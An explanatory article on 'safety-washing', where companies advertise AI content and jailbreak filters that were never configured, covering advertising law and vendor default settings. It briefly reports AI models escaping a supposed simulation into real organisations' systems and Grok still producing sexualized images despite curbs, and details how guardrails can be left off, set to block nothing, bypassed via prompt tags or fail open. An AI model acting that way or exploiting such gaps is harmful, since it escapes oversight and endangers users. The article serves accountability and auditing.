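# Safety-washing with AI safeguards that were never switched on

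## What it means to advertise a safeguard that is not switched on

Safety-washing means giving a misleading impression that a product or company is safe or puts safety first. One form of it is advertising AI safeguards that were never switched on. Many companies build products on an AI model bought from another firm. The seller usually offers safeguards too, such as filters for harmful text, monitoring for abuse, or limits on how long it keeps data. Some of these do nothing until the buyer sets them up. If the buyer never does but tells its customers that the safeguards protect them, the customers are relying on protection they do not have.

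### Vendors, deployers and the filter in between

The vendor is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the company that puts it into a product and offers it to users. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), from the US think tank Center for American Progress, gives the example of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, where OpenAI was the vendor and Snap was the deployer. A company can also be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

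When a user types a message into such a product, the deployer's software adds its own instructions and sends both to the vendor's servers through an API, which lets one program call another. The model writes a reply, which the servers send back. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the message on its way in or the reply on its way out and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Whether a filter runs depends on the configuration. Some vendors run certain filters for every customer by default; otherwise, the deployer has to attach the filter in a settings panel or call it from its own code.

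A missing filter is hard to notice because training alone makes the model refuse some requests. A product with no filter can still refuse a crude request for something dangerous, and a manager who tries such a request twice before launch will see nothing wrong. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar problem for users, who cannot verify whether an AI agent they use over the internet runs the safeguard its operator claims to run.

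The vendor may also not know whether a safeguard is switched on. When the Center for American Progress reviewed the policies of six large vendors in 2024, all six had content safety tools, and at least three offered them at no charge. But "content safety tools only work when turned on", as the think tank put it, and deployers were mostly free to leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its abuse monitoring before granting them. Snapchat's users reported bad replies only to Snap, so OpenAI could not directly see what went wrong. Vendors have since changed their terms, but the division of labor is the same.

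"This filter protects our users" is a much stronger claim than "the vendor offers this filter." Anyone can check whether a vendor offers a filter by reading its website. The filter protects the deployer's users only if the deployer set it up, it covers every route by which users reach a model, nobody has since turned it off, and it catches a fair share of what it is meant to catch. Any of these conditions can fail while the vendor's page remains accurate.

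### An invented example: the tutoring company

A hypothetical company sells AI tutoring to schools and families. It handles 40,000 conversations a day over three routes, one of which is a backup model used when the main one is unavailable. The company states on its website that "every conversation is protected by content and jailbreak filters". A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its rules forbid.

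| Route | Conversations a day | Content filter | Jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 28,000 | Set | Never set |
| Phone app | 8,000 | Not set | Never set |
| Backup model | 4,000 | Not set | Never set |
| All routes | 40,000 | On for 28,000 (70%) | On for none |

An engineer at this company could truthfully report that a content filter screens most conversations. The claim on the website is still false for all 40,000 conversations, because the company promises two filters and no conversation has both. The 12,000 conversations on the phone app and the backup model have neither filter.

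### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The suffix comes from whitewash, the cheap paint, which by the 17th century had also come to stand for covering up faults. Its modern career began with the environment. According to NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, Jay Westerveld, then a student, coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay, after a hotel in Fiji asked its guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, which also happened to save the hotel money. (Some accounts put the word in the 1960s, but NRDC can point to a particular essay.)

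Critics of the technology industry later adapted it into "ethics-washing," which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and prevent costly regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) says that in such firms, ethics has become an asset for the company's reputation and no longer constrains its decisions.

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed an AI version of greenwashing. It opens with a butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintains at low cost and spends heavily to advertise. It then turns to a startup that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The word was already in use, according to a commenter who remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018. The definition that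 fits best here comes from *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which applied the term to misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company.

That definition joins two different accusations, one about a company and one about a particular safeguard, and most of the public argument has been about the company. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement against the "safety" branding of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on the ground that Anthropic was racing to build AI that improves itself. Whether that charge is fair depends on contested judgments about strategy and risk, and no internal document would settle it. A claim that a filter protects a product's users is much narrower, and someone with access can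 check it by looking at the configuration.

Researchers use the word in a third way, to mean presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. MT-Bench, a common alignment test, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability, higher than the ability tests' average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A vendor could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by training a bigger model. For a deployer, the main lesson is that a vendor's good score on a "safety" test may be weak evidence of safety, and it is no evidence of which filters the deployer has set.

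None of these definitions strictly requires a lie. Scholl suspected that some of the hotel signs came from people who earnestly cared. The US legal test for deception also depends on what an advertisement conveys, regardless of the advertiser's intent.

The harm does not depend on the motive either. *Beware safety-washing* lists a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to do the real work among the effects. A school that believes in the tutoring company's filters may supervise its students less closely. And if the sentence brings in customers without the jailbreak filter, the company has little commercial reason to have an engineer spend a week setting it up.

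### Five gaps between the claim and the product

The tutoring company's jailbreak filter is the central case. The vendor offers the filter and the company advertises it, but nobody ever set it up. Jin and colleagues design their system to protect against a deployer who "skips or misconfigures a guardrail", whether through negligence or malice. Similarly, in March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that helps companies document their compliance with security standards, of hosting "trust pages" that listed measures its customers had never implemented, The American Bazaar reported. Delve denies the allegations.

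A safeguard can also be on for some routes or users and absent for others, like the tutoring company's content filter. This gap is probably the easiest to leave by accident, because someone who checks only the main route will find the safeguard working. In 2024 Google Play required generative AI apps on Android to let users report bad output from inside the app, but the Center for American Progress noted that the web versions of the same products did not necessarily have the feature.

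Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how an audience can miss such a limit in a company's wording. In January 2026, after wide criticism over sexualized images of real people, xAI announced on the social network X that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) left out the limit to that account, and many readers will have taken the announcement to cover all of Grok. The announcement did not mention Grok's separate website, as Matthews (2026) pointed out in The Washington Times, and Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, could still generate photorealistic nudity there.

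A claim about a safeguard can also become false after the company writes it, if someone turns the safeguard off and the claim stays up. At the tutoring company, this might happen if the content filter kept blocking biology homework and an engineer disabled it to stop the complaints. Auditors guard against this problem by dating their opinions. METR evaluates AI models, and the auditor's opinion in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of its security controls as of August 1, 2025. The auditor warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, and the opinion holds only if a subcontractor applied its own share of them. Advertisements seldom include such dates or conditions. Company-wide commitments can lapse in the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a Future of Life Institute report which found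 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

A filter can also run and still work poorly. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter model, on a public collection of chat messages. It caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. This was one filter on one set of messages, and others may do better. But suppose the tutoring company's content filter performed the same way, and unsafe messages were spread across the three routes in proportion to their traffic. Of every 100 unsafe messages, 70 would pass through the website, where the filter would stop about 38. If the company extended the filter to all three routes without improving it, the filter would stop 54. For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a safeguard ran as proof of safety.

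It can be hard to tell from outside whether a safeguard works poorly or covers only some cases. In February 2026, after the new curbs on Grok, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and still got sexualized images, even when they warned it that the people shown did not consent. The result would be the same whether the curbs didn't cover those conversations or covered them and failed.

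The plainest gap is a safeguard that never existed. This would be the tutoring company's situation if its vendor had offered no jailbreak filter and the company had built none. The closest legal precedents concern "AI washing", overstating what a company's AI does or claiming to have AI when it has none. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI-driven abilities that they could not substantiate (Fortune, 2026). A company that advertises a nonexistent safeguard has a harder time pleading confusion, since there was no vendor feature for it to misunderstand.

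These gaps need different fixes. The tutoring company can set its jailbreak filter in perhaps a week and extend its content filter to the other two routes in an afternoon. A company with a weak filter needs to test and tune it, or claim less for it. Where no safeguard exists, the only quick fix is to remove the sentence advertising it.

### How the gap arises without a lie

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) traces many false claims about AI to the chain of people between those who build a system and those who deploy it. Roles have become specialized, and a misunderstanding or a lie can enter at any handover. At the tutoring company, three ordinary handovers would be enough to produce a false claim.

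Marketing staff often start from the vendor's page, which might list content and jailbreak filters among the platform's features. A copywriter who changes "the platform includes" to "every conversation is protected by" is now claiming that the filters are switched on, not just available, and may well think the change is only one of style. Templates carry the same risk. According to Inc., Delve responded to the accusations by saying that its templates were only starting points, which customers had to finalize. Even if so, a customer who publishes the pre-written text without checking it may be making a false claim.

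Engineers make assumptions about default settings. The engineer who set the content filter for the website may have believed that the setting applied to the whole account, and a colleague who later built the phone app may have believed the same. Vendors' documentation does not always make this clear. In 2024 the Center for American Progress found the relevant information scattered across help forums, technical reference pages and legal policy centers, and missing from the quick-start guides that a busy deployer is most likely to read.

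Even experts can make this mistake. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. No customer saw this statement, which was an instruction to a model, but whoever wrote it presumably believed it.

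Sales questionnaires are the third source of these false claims. A school district asks the tutoring company whether it screens for jailbreak attempts. A salesperson with a deadline searches the vendor's security documents, finds a paragraph on jailbreak filters and answers yes. The district records this as a fact about the tutoring company. Months later, a copywriter checking the claim on the website may find the questionnaire and take it as confirmation, although both rely on the same vendor document and nobody has checked the settings to see whether the filter is on.

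A company that advertises a jailbreak filter may not know at first that the filter is off. Once an engineer notices and tells someone who could change the website, leaving the claim up is a decision. Such decisions now carry legal risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, interprets their case as arguing that the company's statements about ChatGPT's safety had misled consumers.

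## Working out what a safeguard claim promises

People have to work out what a safeguard claim means before they can check whether it is true. Advertising law helps because regulators and courts have spent decades deciding what ordinary people take from an advertisement. The main US regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices.

### The test for deception

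In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but federal courts have relied on it since.

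If reasonable people could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC holds the company responsible for the false one, even if only a significant minority would take it that way. The FTC does not have to find a customer whom the advertisement actually fooled. The company is not responsible for foolish interpretations. The FTC's example is the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

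When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the perspective of an ordinary member of that group. The tutoring company writes its home page for parents, most of whom have never heard of a jailbreak filter, and its technical documents for a school district's security staff, who have. The same sentence could mislead the parents but inform the staff accurately.

The materiality of a safeguard claim will seldom be in doubt. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if it significantly involves health or safety, or if the seller knew or should have known that it was false. A claim can also be material because it affects how people use a product, even if it doesn't affect whether they buy it. For example, the FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. A claim about the AI tutor's filters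 likewise affects conduct if it leads a parent to leave a child alone with the tutor.

The FTC is more reluctant to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. A filter is close to the opposite, because parents cannot see it and may never see the conversation in which it was missing.

The test in EU and UK law is instead how the "average consumer", someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, would understand a claim. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead with factually correct information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive that consumer and change a decision about the product. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has much the same test. Both laws protect consumers, and separate rules on misleading marketing cover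 business buyers such as schools.

### Implied claims and half-truths

An express claim is one that the company states directly. An implied claim is one that a reasonable reader would infer. The FTC identifies implied claims from the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other. The advertisement's net impression is what it conveys as a whole.

Two true statements can imply a false or unsupported one. *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission* (Henderson, 2000) upheld the FTC's case against the makers of Doan's, a painkiller. The company truthfully advertised Doan's as effective for back pain and as containing an ingredient that other non-prescription painkillers lacked. Together, these claims implied that the ingredient made Doan's better than its rivals at relieving back pain, but the company had no evidence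 for that. The company objected that its market share had hardly grown during the campaign, but the court replied that a claim can be material even if it fails to sell anything. A tutoring website could produce a similar effect by putting "Your child's safety comes first" directly above "Our AI vendor offers jailbreak filters".

A half-truth is a true claim that misleads because of what it leaves out. Companies do not have to tell customers everything that might interest them, but the FTC treats an omission as deceptive when customers need the missing fact to avoid being misled by a claim or by a reasonable expectation the company has created. The tutoring company's claim "We filter harmful content on our website" is true, but it becomes a half-truth on the download page for the phone app, because no filter runs in the app.

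The closest precedent for AI safeguards is a case about cheese advertisements. In the 1980s Kraft truthfully advertised that each of its cheese slices was "made from five ounces of milk", and it linked the milk to the calcium that growing children need. But processing removes about 30% of the milk's calcium, which the average consumer was unlikely to know, and the FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had all of it. In *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, a federal appeals court upheld that finding because "even literally true statements can have misleading implications" (Flaum, 1992).

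"Built on a model with jailbreak filters" likewise describes an ingredient, but the customer cares about whether the filters are active in the finished product. The average parent is no more likely to know that a filter needs setting up than to know that calcium is lost in cheesemaking.

Kraft also argued that five commissioners cannot know what shoppers infer from an advertisement, and that the FTC should have to prove implied claims with outside evidence such as consumer surveys. The court refused to require this where an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Still, Flaum accepted that the argument had force as a matter of policy, and warned the FTC against a "fishing expedition" for claims that consumers would barely notice. An administrative judge had found that Kraft's advertisements showing children posing for a class picture implied that Kraft slices had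 more calcium than imitation ones. The commissioners had shown some restraint by rejecting that finding, partly because those advertisements never compared the two products.

### Disclaimers

A footnote may not correct a misleading impression, even if it is accurate. In 1987 Kraft added a line to its advertisements stating that a slice had 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The line was accurate and specific, but the administrative judge found it confusing and too inconspicuous to change the impression that the rest of the advertisement gave.

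A company mailed people checks that signed them up for a paid internet service when cashed. In a 2006 case, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, likewise held that truthful fine print on the back of the checks did not protect the company.

According to the FTC, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company can also break the law by using a deceptive claim to get a customer's attention, even if it tells the truth before the sale. So a correct table of settings deep in the tutoring company's help pages would probably not make up for a false claim on its home page. Small print can be enough for a minor qualification, but few parents would consider a filter being off minor.

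### Where puffery ends

Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously, such as "the friendliest tutor in the world". The FTC generally leaves it alone. It also leaves most opinions alone, unless the speaker does not honestly hold them or the audience reasonably takes them as statements of fact.

Context can turn puffery into a claim. A seller of television antennas once defended the phrase "electronic miracle" as puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, would help persuade customers that the antenna really was better than others. Similarly, "industry-leading safety" gives a reader little to test when it appears alone as a slogan, but beside a chart of safety scores it is a comparison with other companies that someone could check.

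Companies have less room to exaggerate about safety than about most things. In a 1972 case over Firestone's tires, the FTC wrote that it required "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects regulators to treat AI the same way, and to compare words such as "safe" and "age-appropriate" with what a model does. Its example is Kumma, an AI teddy bear sold as a friendly companion for children, which told testers from a consumer group where to find knives and matches.

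Courts may also be growing less willing to accept the puffery defense outside consumer law. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a Delaware court declined to treat false claims about a working AI product as puffery. That case concerned investors, who can sue for fraud, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a slogan aimed at parents.

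### Breaking a claim into parts

To find out what a claim promises, begin with everything the audience sees together, including headlines, feature names, badges and footnotes. Then:

1. List each safeguard that the company names, and each one that a reasonable reader would infer.
2. For each safeguard, write down which users it is supposed to protect.
3. Write down the routes by which those users reach a model.
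4. Write down when the protection is supposed to apply.
5. Write down how much protection the wording suggests. "Screens for" is weaker than "blocks", and "blocks" is weaker than "prevents".

When a company sets no limit on a claim, readers are unlikely to supply one. "We filter harmful content" covers the phone app unless something nearby excludes it. A claim in the present tense applies to every day the page stays up. It also covers the whole of a conversation, which matters because the group that tested Kumma found that its safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

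The result should be a list of statements that an engineer can confirm or deny, such as "a jailbreak filter runs today on every message sent from the phone app". If colleagues disagree about what a sentence implies, they can show the page to a dozen parents and ask what it promises. The FTC accepts such surveys and tests as evidence of what a claim means, though a dozen answers from friendly customers would carry little weight in a dispute.

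Here are five sentences the tutoring company might publish for parents. Assume that its vendor offers both filters and that only the company's engineers can set them.

| Wording | What it states | What a parent may infer | At the tutoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Built on a model with industry-leading safety" | The vendor's model is among the safest | The tutor is among the safest | Depends on the model and the context |
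| "Our AI vendor offers content and jailbreak filters" | The vendor has both filters | Both filters run in the tutor | Statement true, inference false |
| "Your plan includes access to content and jailbreak filters" | The customer can use both filters | Both are on, or the school can turn them on | False |
| "We use content and jailbreak filters to help keep students safe" | The company runs both filters | Both run wherever students use the tutor | False, as no jailbreak filter runs |
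| "Every conversation is filtered" | A filter runs on every conversation | The filter catches most harmful material | False for 12,000 of 40,000 conversations a day |

"Built on a model with industry-leading safety" is the hardest claim to judge. If the vendor trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, every product built on the model includes that training, and the company can fairly take some credit for choosing it. But if the vendor's reputation rests partly on filters that customers must set up, and the company never set them up, the claim overstates the tutor's safety.

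Saying that the plan "includes access to" the filters is false even when taken literally, though it sounds cautious and a lawyer may well prefer it. Only the company's engineers have access. A school that buys the plan gets neither the filters nor a switch to turn them on. If schools did have a switch, the sentence would be literally true, but the company would still have to make clear that the filters are off by default.

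In "we use content and jailbreak filters to help keep students safe", the word "help" lowers how much protection a parent should expect. It does not limit the coverage, and a filter that never runs does not help at all.

"Every conversation is filtered" covers every route but is vague about which filter is used. The company could make it literally true by extending the content filter to the phone app and the backup model while leaving the jailbreak filter off. That might satisfy a parent, but a security specialist who had asked about jailbreaks would need the company to name the filter.

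### When the sentence about the vendor is literally true

"Our AI vendor offers content and jailbreak filters" is accurate, and the company might argue that accuracy is enough. Suppose it sends the sentence to a large school district's security team, in a document titled "Vendor capabilities". The sentence attributes the filters to the vendor and doesn't mention the tutor. The team buys software for a living and knows that settings vary between customers. Farther down the page, under "Our configuration", the company lists what it has switched on.

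That is a good defense. The FTC judges a claim aimed at specialists by what those specialists know, much as it would judge a drug advertisement addressed to doctors. It has also dismissed cases where nobody showed that buyers drew the alleged inference. In one, its staff argued that customers in Alaska would assume that a seller's unmarked crafts were handmade by Alaska Natives. The staff had no evidence of this, and the commissioners would not infer it from the goods alone.

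The defense is weaker if any of these facts is missing. If the page is for parents, hardly any readers will know that settings vary, and they may reasonably wonder why the company would mention a filter it doesn't use. If the sentence appears under the heading "How we protect your child", a fact about the vendor becomes a claim about the tutor. And if the company's emails show that it chose the wording to make parents think the filters were on, the FTC will presume that this interpretation is reasonable because the company intended it.

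The defense can also fail when the reader is an expert. A specialist who knows that settings vary still does not know how this company has set its own. Suppose the district asks in its questionnaire, "Do you screen for jailbreak attempts?" and the company replies, "Our AI vendor offers jailbreak filters." The district asked because the answer differs from one company to the next, and in reply to that question, the sentence sounds like a yes. A careful specialist might notice the evasion and ask again, but a company that knows its filter is off should not count on that.

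### Claims made to other businesses

The FTC's 2026 action against Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing company, shows that consumer protection law can apply to companies that sell only to schools or other firms.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox began selling small businesses a service named "Active Listening" in 2023. Cox told them that AI picked out relevant conversations overheard by phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that they could advertise to people nearby who were ready to buy. Another firm, MindSift, supplied the service, which Cox sold under its own brand. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling lists of email addresses at a large markup.

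Cox had also claimed that the people it listened to had "opted in". That is close to a safeguard claim, because it assured buyers that a protection for third parties was in place. When customers questioned whether the service was lawful, Cox pointed to the terms people accept when they install an app. The FTC replied that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to something so invasive. It also said that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting the recordings without adequate consent would itself have broken the law.

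Two details of the complaint apply to AI safeguards. The FTC counted the service's name as one of the ways Cox made its claims, so a company may make a claim just by calling a feature "Jailbreak Shield". The FTC also objected to a claim that was true for only some of the data. Cox had promised lists of people in a chosen area, such as within ten miles of Orlando, but only a fraction of the people on them lived near the customer. A company that claims to have a filter is open to the same objection if the filter covers only one route out of three.

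Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and MindSift and a third firm, 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each, to refund Cox's customers. The FTC also charged those two firms with supplying the marketing materials that Cox used to mislead its customers. Cox explained that its local marketing team had "relied on marketing materials provided to us by a third-party vendor", according to Gizmodo. PPC Land reports that the FTC announced on August 27, 2026, that the orders were final. Cox's order bars it from misrepresenting the features of its marketing services "expressly or by implication", in the FTC's words.

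Cox settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. The alleged falsehoods were also blatant, and the customers were small businesses with little means of checking them. The case shows that business buyers are covered, but it doesn't show how the FTC would treat a subtler claim about a vendor's filters in a document written for specialists.

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts Cox as the FTC's thirteenth action since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. In several of the recent cases, the FTC alleged that the company lacked enough evidence for its claims. The duty to have that evidence is separate from the duty to tell the truth.

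## Finding out which safeguards are switched on

The first evidence to collect for a safeguard claim is the product's own configuration. To read it correctly, an engineer has to know the vendor's default settings, which apply when the deployer hasn't chosen any. These defaults differ between vendors, between services from the same vendor, and sometimes between versions of the same model.

### Five kinds of safeguard

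Some safeguards are always on, and no customer can remove them. Others are on by default, but the deployer can weaken them or turn them off. Many are off until the deployer sets them. Some vendors offer a safeguard as a separate service, which has no effect unless the deployer's code sends it text and acts on the result. A safeguard can also be a contract term or an account setting, such as an agreement that the vendor will delete conversations sooner than usual. It may not appear in the product's code, so someone has to check the signed contract or the account.

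A company can advertise an always-on safeguard without setting anything up, as long as it claims protection only against the harms that safeguard covers. Any other kind of safeguard needs checking to see whether it is switched on.

### What happens if the deployer does nothing

Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. According to Google's *Safety settings*, as of October 27, 2026, each filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models and stays off until the developer turns it on. Google always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers child safety, and developers cannot adjust this.

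If the tutoring company had built on a current Gemini model without configuring any safety settings, it would have had Google's child-safety protections but none of the five adjustable filters. The company's claim about jailbreak filters would have been false from the first day.

The available filters also depend on how a company accesses the model. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide to using Gemini through its app-building toolkit Firebase, does not list jailbreaks among the categories that an app can filter. A company that set a jailbreak filter on its website might therefore have no equivalent setting in a phone app built with Firebase.

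Google also sells Gemini through its cloud platform, where the adjustable filters are off by default as well. But *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for that platform, gives two conflicting defaults. One passage lists Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, while another, much further down, lists blocking at medium probability and above as the default. Google had not corrected this by July 2026. An engineer who read only the second passage would reasonably believe that the filters were on.

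Developers turn on the cloud platform's jailbreak filter by choosing a threshold. One of the choices, "BLOCK_NONE", makes the filter score each prompt but block nothing, so an engineer could truthfully report that such a filter was on.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many companies through a service called Bedrock. A customer can define a "guardrail", a bundle of filters and other checks, and name it when calling a model. Bedrock applies no guardrail to a call that doesn't name one, according to AWS's *InvokeModel*, the reference page for a command that sends prompts to a model. On April 3, 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) announced a central setting that instead enforces one guardrail on every model call across a company's accounts.

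By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above in both prompts and replies, and checks prompts for jailbreaks. Deployers can adjust these filters, but only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft is not accepting new ones.

Even so, a deployer on Azure cannot assume that the filters are running. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, deployers can switch off the content filter for some models in the older version of its portal. If a developer calls one of those models through an API other than the standard one, nothing is filtered unless the developer adds filtering separately.

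A company that buys directly from OpenAI has more to do. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the deployer has to request it, and the model "still generates normally" whatever the service finds. OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the deployer's own policy, so the deployer has to write code to block anything. The service has no category for jailbreaks.

Anthropic uses its own detection models to flag potentially harmful content. It also offers free real-time filters, but deployers must ask Anthropic to enable them. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests that deployers build their own filter by having a smaller model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, screen each message before it reaches the main model. Anthropic calls safety a shared responsibility and warns that its features are "not failsafe".

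The French company Mistral has deployers declare guardrails in each request or attach them to an agent, a model set up to carry out tasks. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, these guardrails check only inputs, so they will not catch a harmful reply to an innocent question. The deployer can send replies to Mistral's separate moderation service.

Contract terms can be harder to trace, especially when one company sells another's model. According to guidance on Microsoft's website, for example, Anthropic processes prompts and replies under its own terms when deployers use its Claude models through Azure, and Microsoft's documentation does not specify what data Anthropic keeps or for how long. A deployer might instead assume that Microsoft's data terms apply. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that Anthropic's automatic safeguards can flag content for its staff to review,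 so some data can leave Azure even if the deployer chose the "Hosted on Azure" option. Before advertising reduced data retention, the deployer would have to read Anthropic's terms and confirm that any special agreement covers its account.

The table summarizes these defaults. The last column dates the documentation where possible.

| Service | If the deployer does nothing | What the deployer has to do | Date |
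|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Five adjustable filters off, core protections on | Set a threshold for each category | October 27, 2026 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Adjustable filters off, including jailbreak | Set thresholds that block | July 2026; jailbreak filter, June 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail | Name one in each call, or enforce one centrally | Central enforcement, April 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Content and jailbreak filters on | Confirm that they are on for each model in use | Not known |
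| OpenAI moderation | No scores and no blocking | Request scores and write code that blocks | Not known |
| Anthropic | Own detection on, extra filters off | Ask for the extra filters or build a screen | Not known |
| Mistral | No guardrail | Declare one in each request or for each agent | 2026 |

### Why a vendor might leave filters off

Google's explanation is "the model's inherent safety". It considers the model's default behavior adequate for most uses and thinks developers should change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. This view has some merit, because a filter added to a model that already refuses many harmful requests may catch little more while still blocking some harmless text.

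Filters that wrongly block text can disrupt work. In December 2025, an Azure customer complained that the company's bots could not process valid customer information, which was disrupting important work (Rehman, 2025). A moderator on Microsoft's support forum blamed the default filters.

Different deployers also need different filters. Google gives the example of a video game, whose writers may want dialogue that a filter would rate as dangerous. Mistral offers a filter that catches tailored medical advice, which might suit a tutoring company but would be a nuisance in a product for doctors. Filters can also slow replies down. Price is a weaker explanation, at least for Google's jailbreak filter and OpenAI's moderation service, which are free.

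Google's argument is weakest for products like the AI tutor. Google itself warns that its models can still generate harmful responses, "especially when they're explicitly prompted", as they are in a jailbreak. A product for children is also not a typical use. In any case, the argument gives a deployer no basis for advertising a filter that is off. (Whether vendors should choose safer defaults is partly a question of who answers for the result.)

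### Taking the inventory

The tutoring company should first list every route to a model. The vendor's bill is a better source for this than engineers' memories, because people tend to forget the same routes that they forgot to configure. The company should match every API key and every model on the bill to a feature of its product. A charge that nobody can explain may come from a free trial or a marking tool for teachers that nobody thought of as part of the tutor.

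A single feature may also use several routes to a model. According to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, deployers attach guardrails separately to model calls, agents, knowledge bases (collections of documents that a model can search) and flows (chains of several steps). A guardrail on the main model call therefore does not show that the agent has one.

The next step is to export the settings for each route from the live product, since the test version may differ. On Azure, a deployer creates a custom filter and then separately attaches it to individual deployments of a model. A carefully designed filter can therefore appear in the control panel without being attached to any deployment.

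A filter can be present and still block nothing, so the exported values need to be read closely. At Mistral, a threshold of 1 disables a category. Bedrock has a "detect mode", which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends for testing a guardrail without affecting customers. If an engineer forgets to change the mode after testing, the company will record harmful messages without blocking any of them.

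Central enforcement needs the same care. AWS's preview guide *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (January 2026) tells administrators to repeat the account-level setup in every region where they want the guardrail. Developers can also tag part of a prompt so that the guardrail checks only that part. The guide advises administrators to ignore such tags, but the sample policy just below that advice honors them. If an engineer pasted in the sample, developers could still use tags to keep the rest of a prompt from being checked.

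An auditor also needs to check that the product calls the filter, because the settings alone cannot prove this. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, describes setting up an Azure filter to block content of medium severity, attaching it to a model and building an agent on that model. Klymok then tried to trigger every category, and the agent replied normally each time. A moderator answered that the setup was probably fine and that the filter seemed to work when someone tested the model directly, but that the older version of the portal might not be applying it to agents. This diagnosis was tentative, and Klymok had also reported failures outside the agent. Whatever the cause, an auditor who looked only at the control panel would have recorded the filter as on.

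For most routes, the company can tell from its logs whether a safeguard ran. When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the request fails with an error code that names the filter, whereas a model's refusal arrives as an ordinary reply. When a Mistral guardrail lets a reply through, Mistral attaches the guardrail's scores to it. If the phone app used Mistral and its replies carried no such scores, the company would know that no guardrail had run there. This check establishes only whether a safeguard ran. To find out how the product handles harmful requests, the company would have to test its behavior.

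Deployers should also find out what happens when the filter fails or times out. A system "fails open" if it then lets messages pass unchecked, and "fails closed" if it blocks them. Azure fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply is marked as successful, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results, which the deployer's code has to look for.

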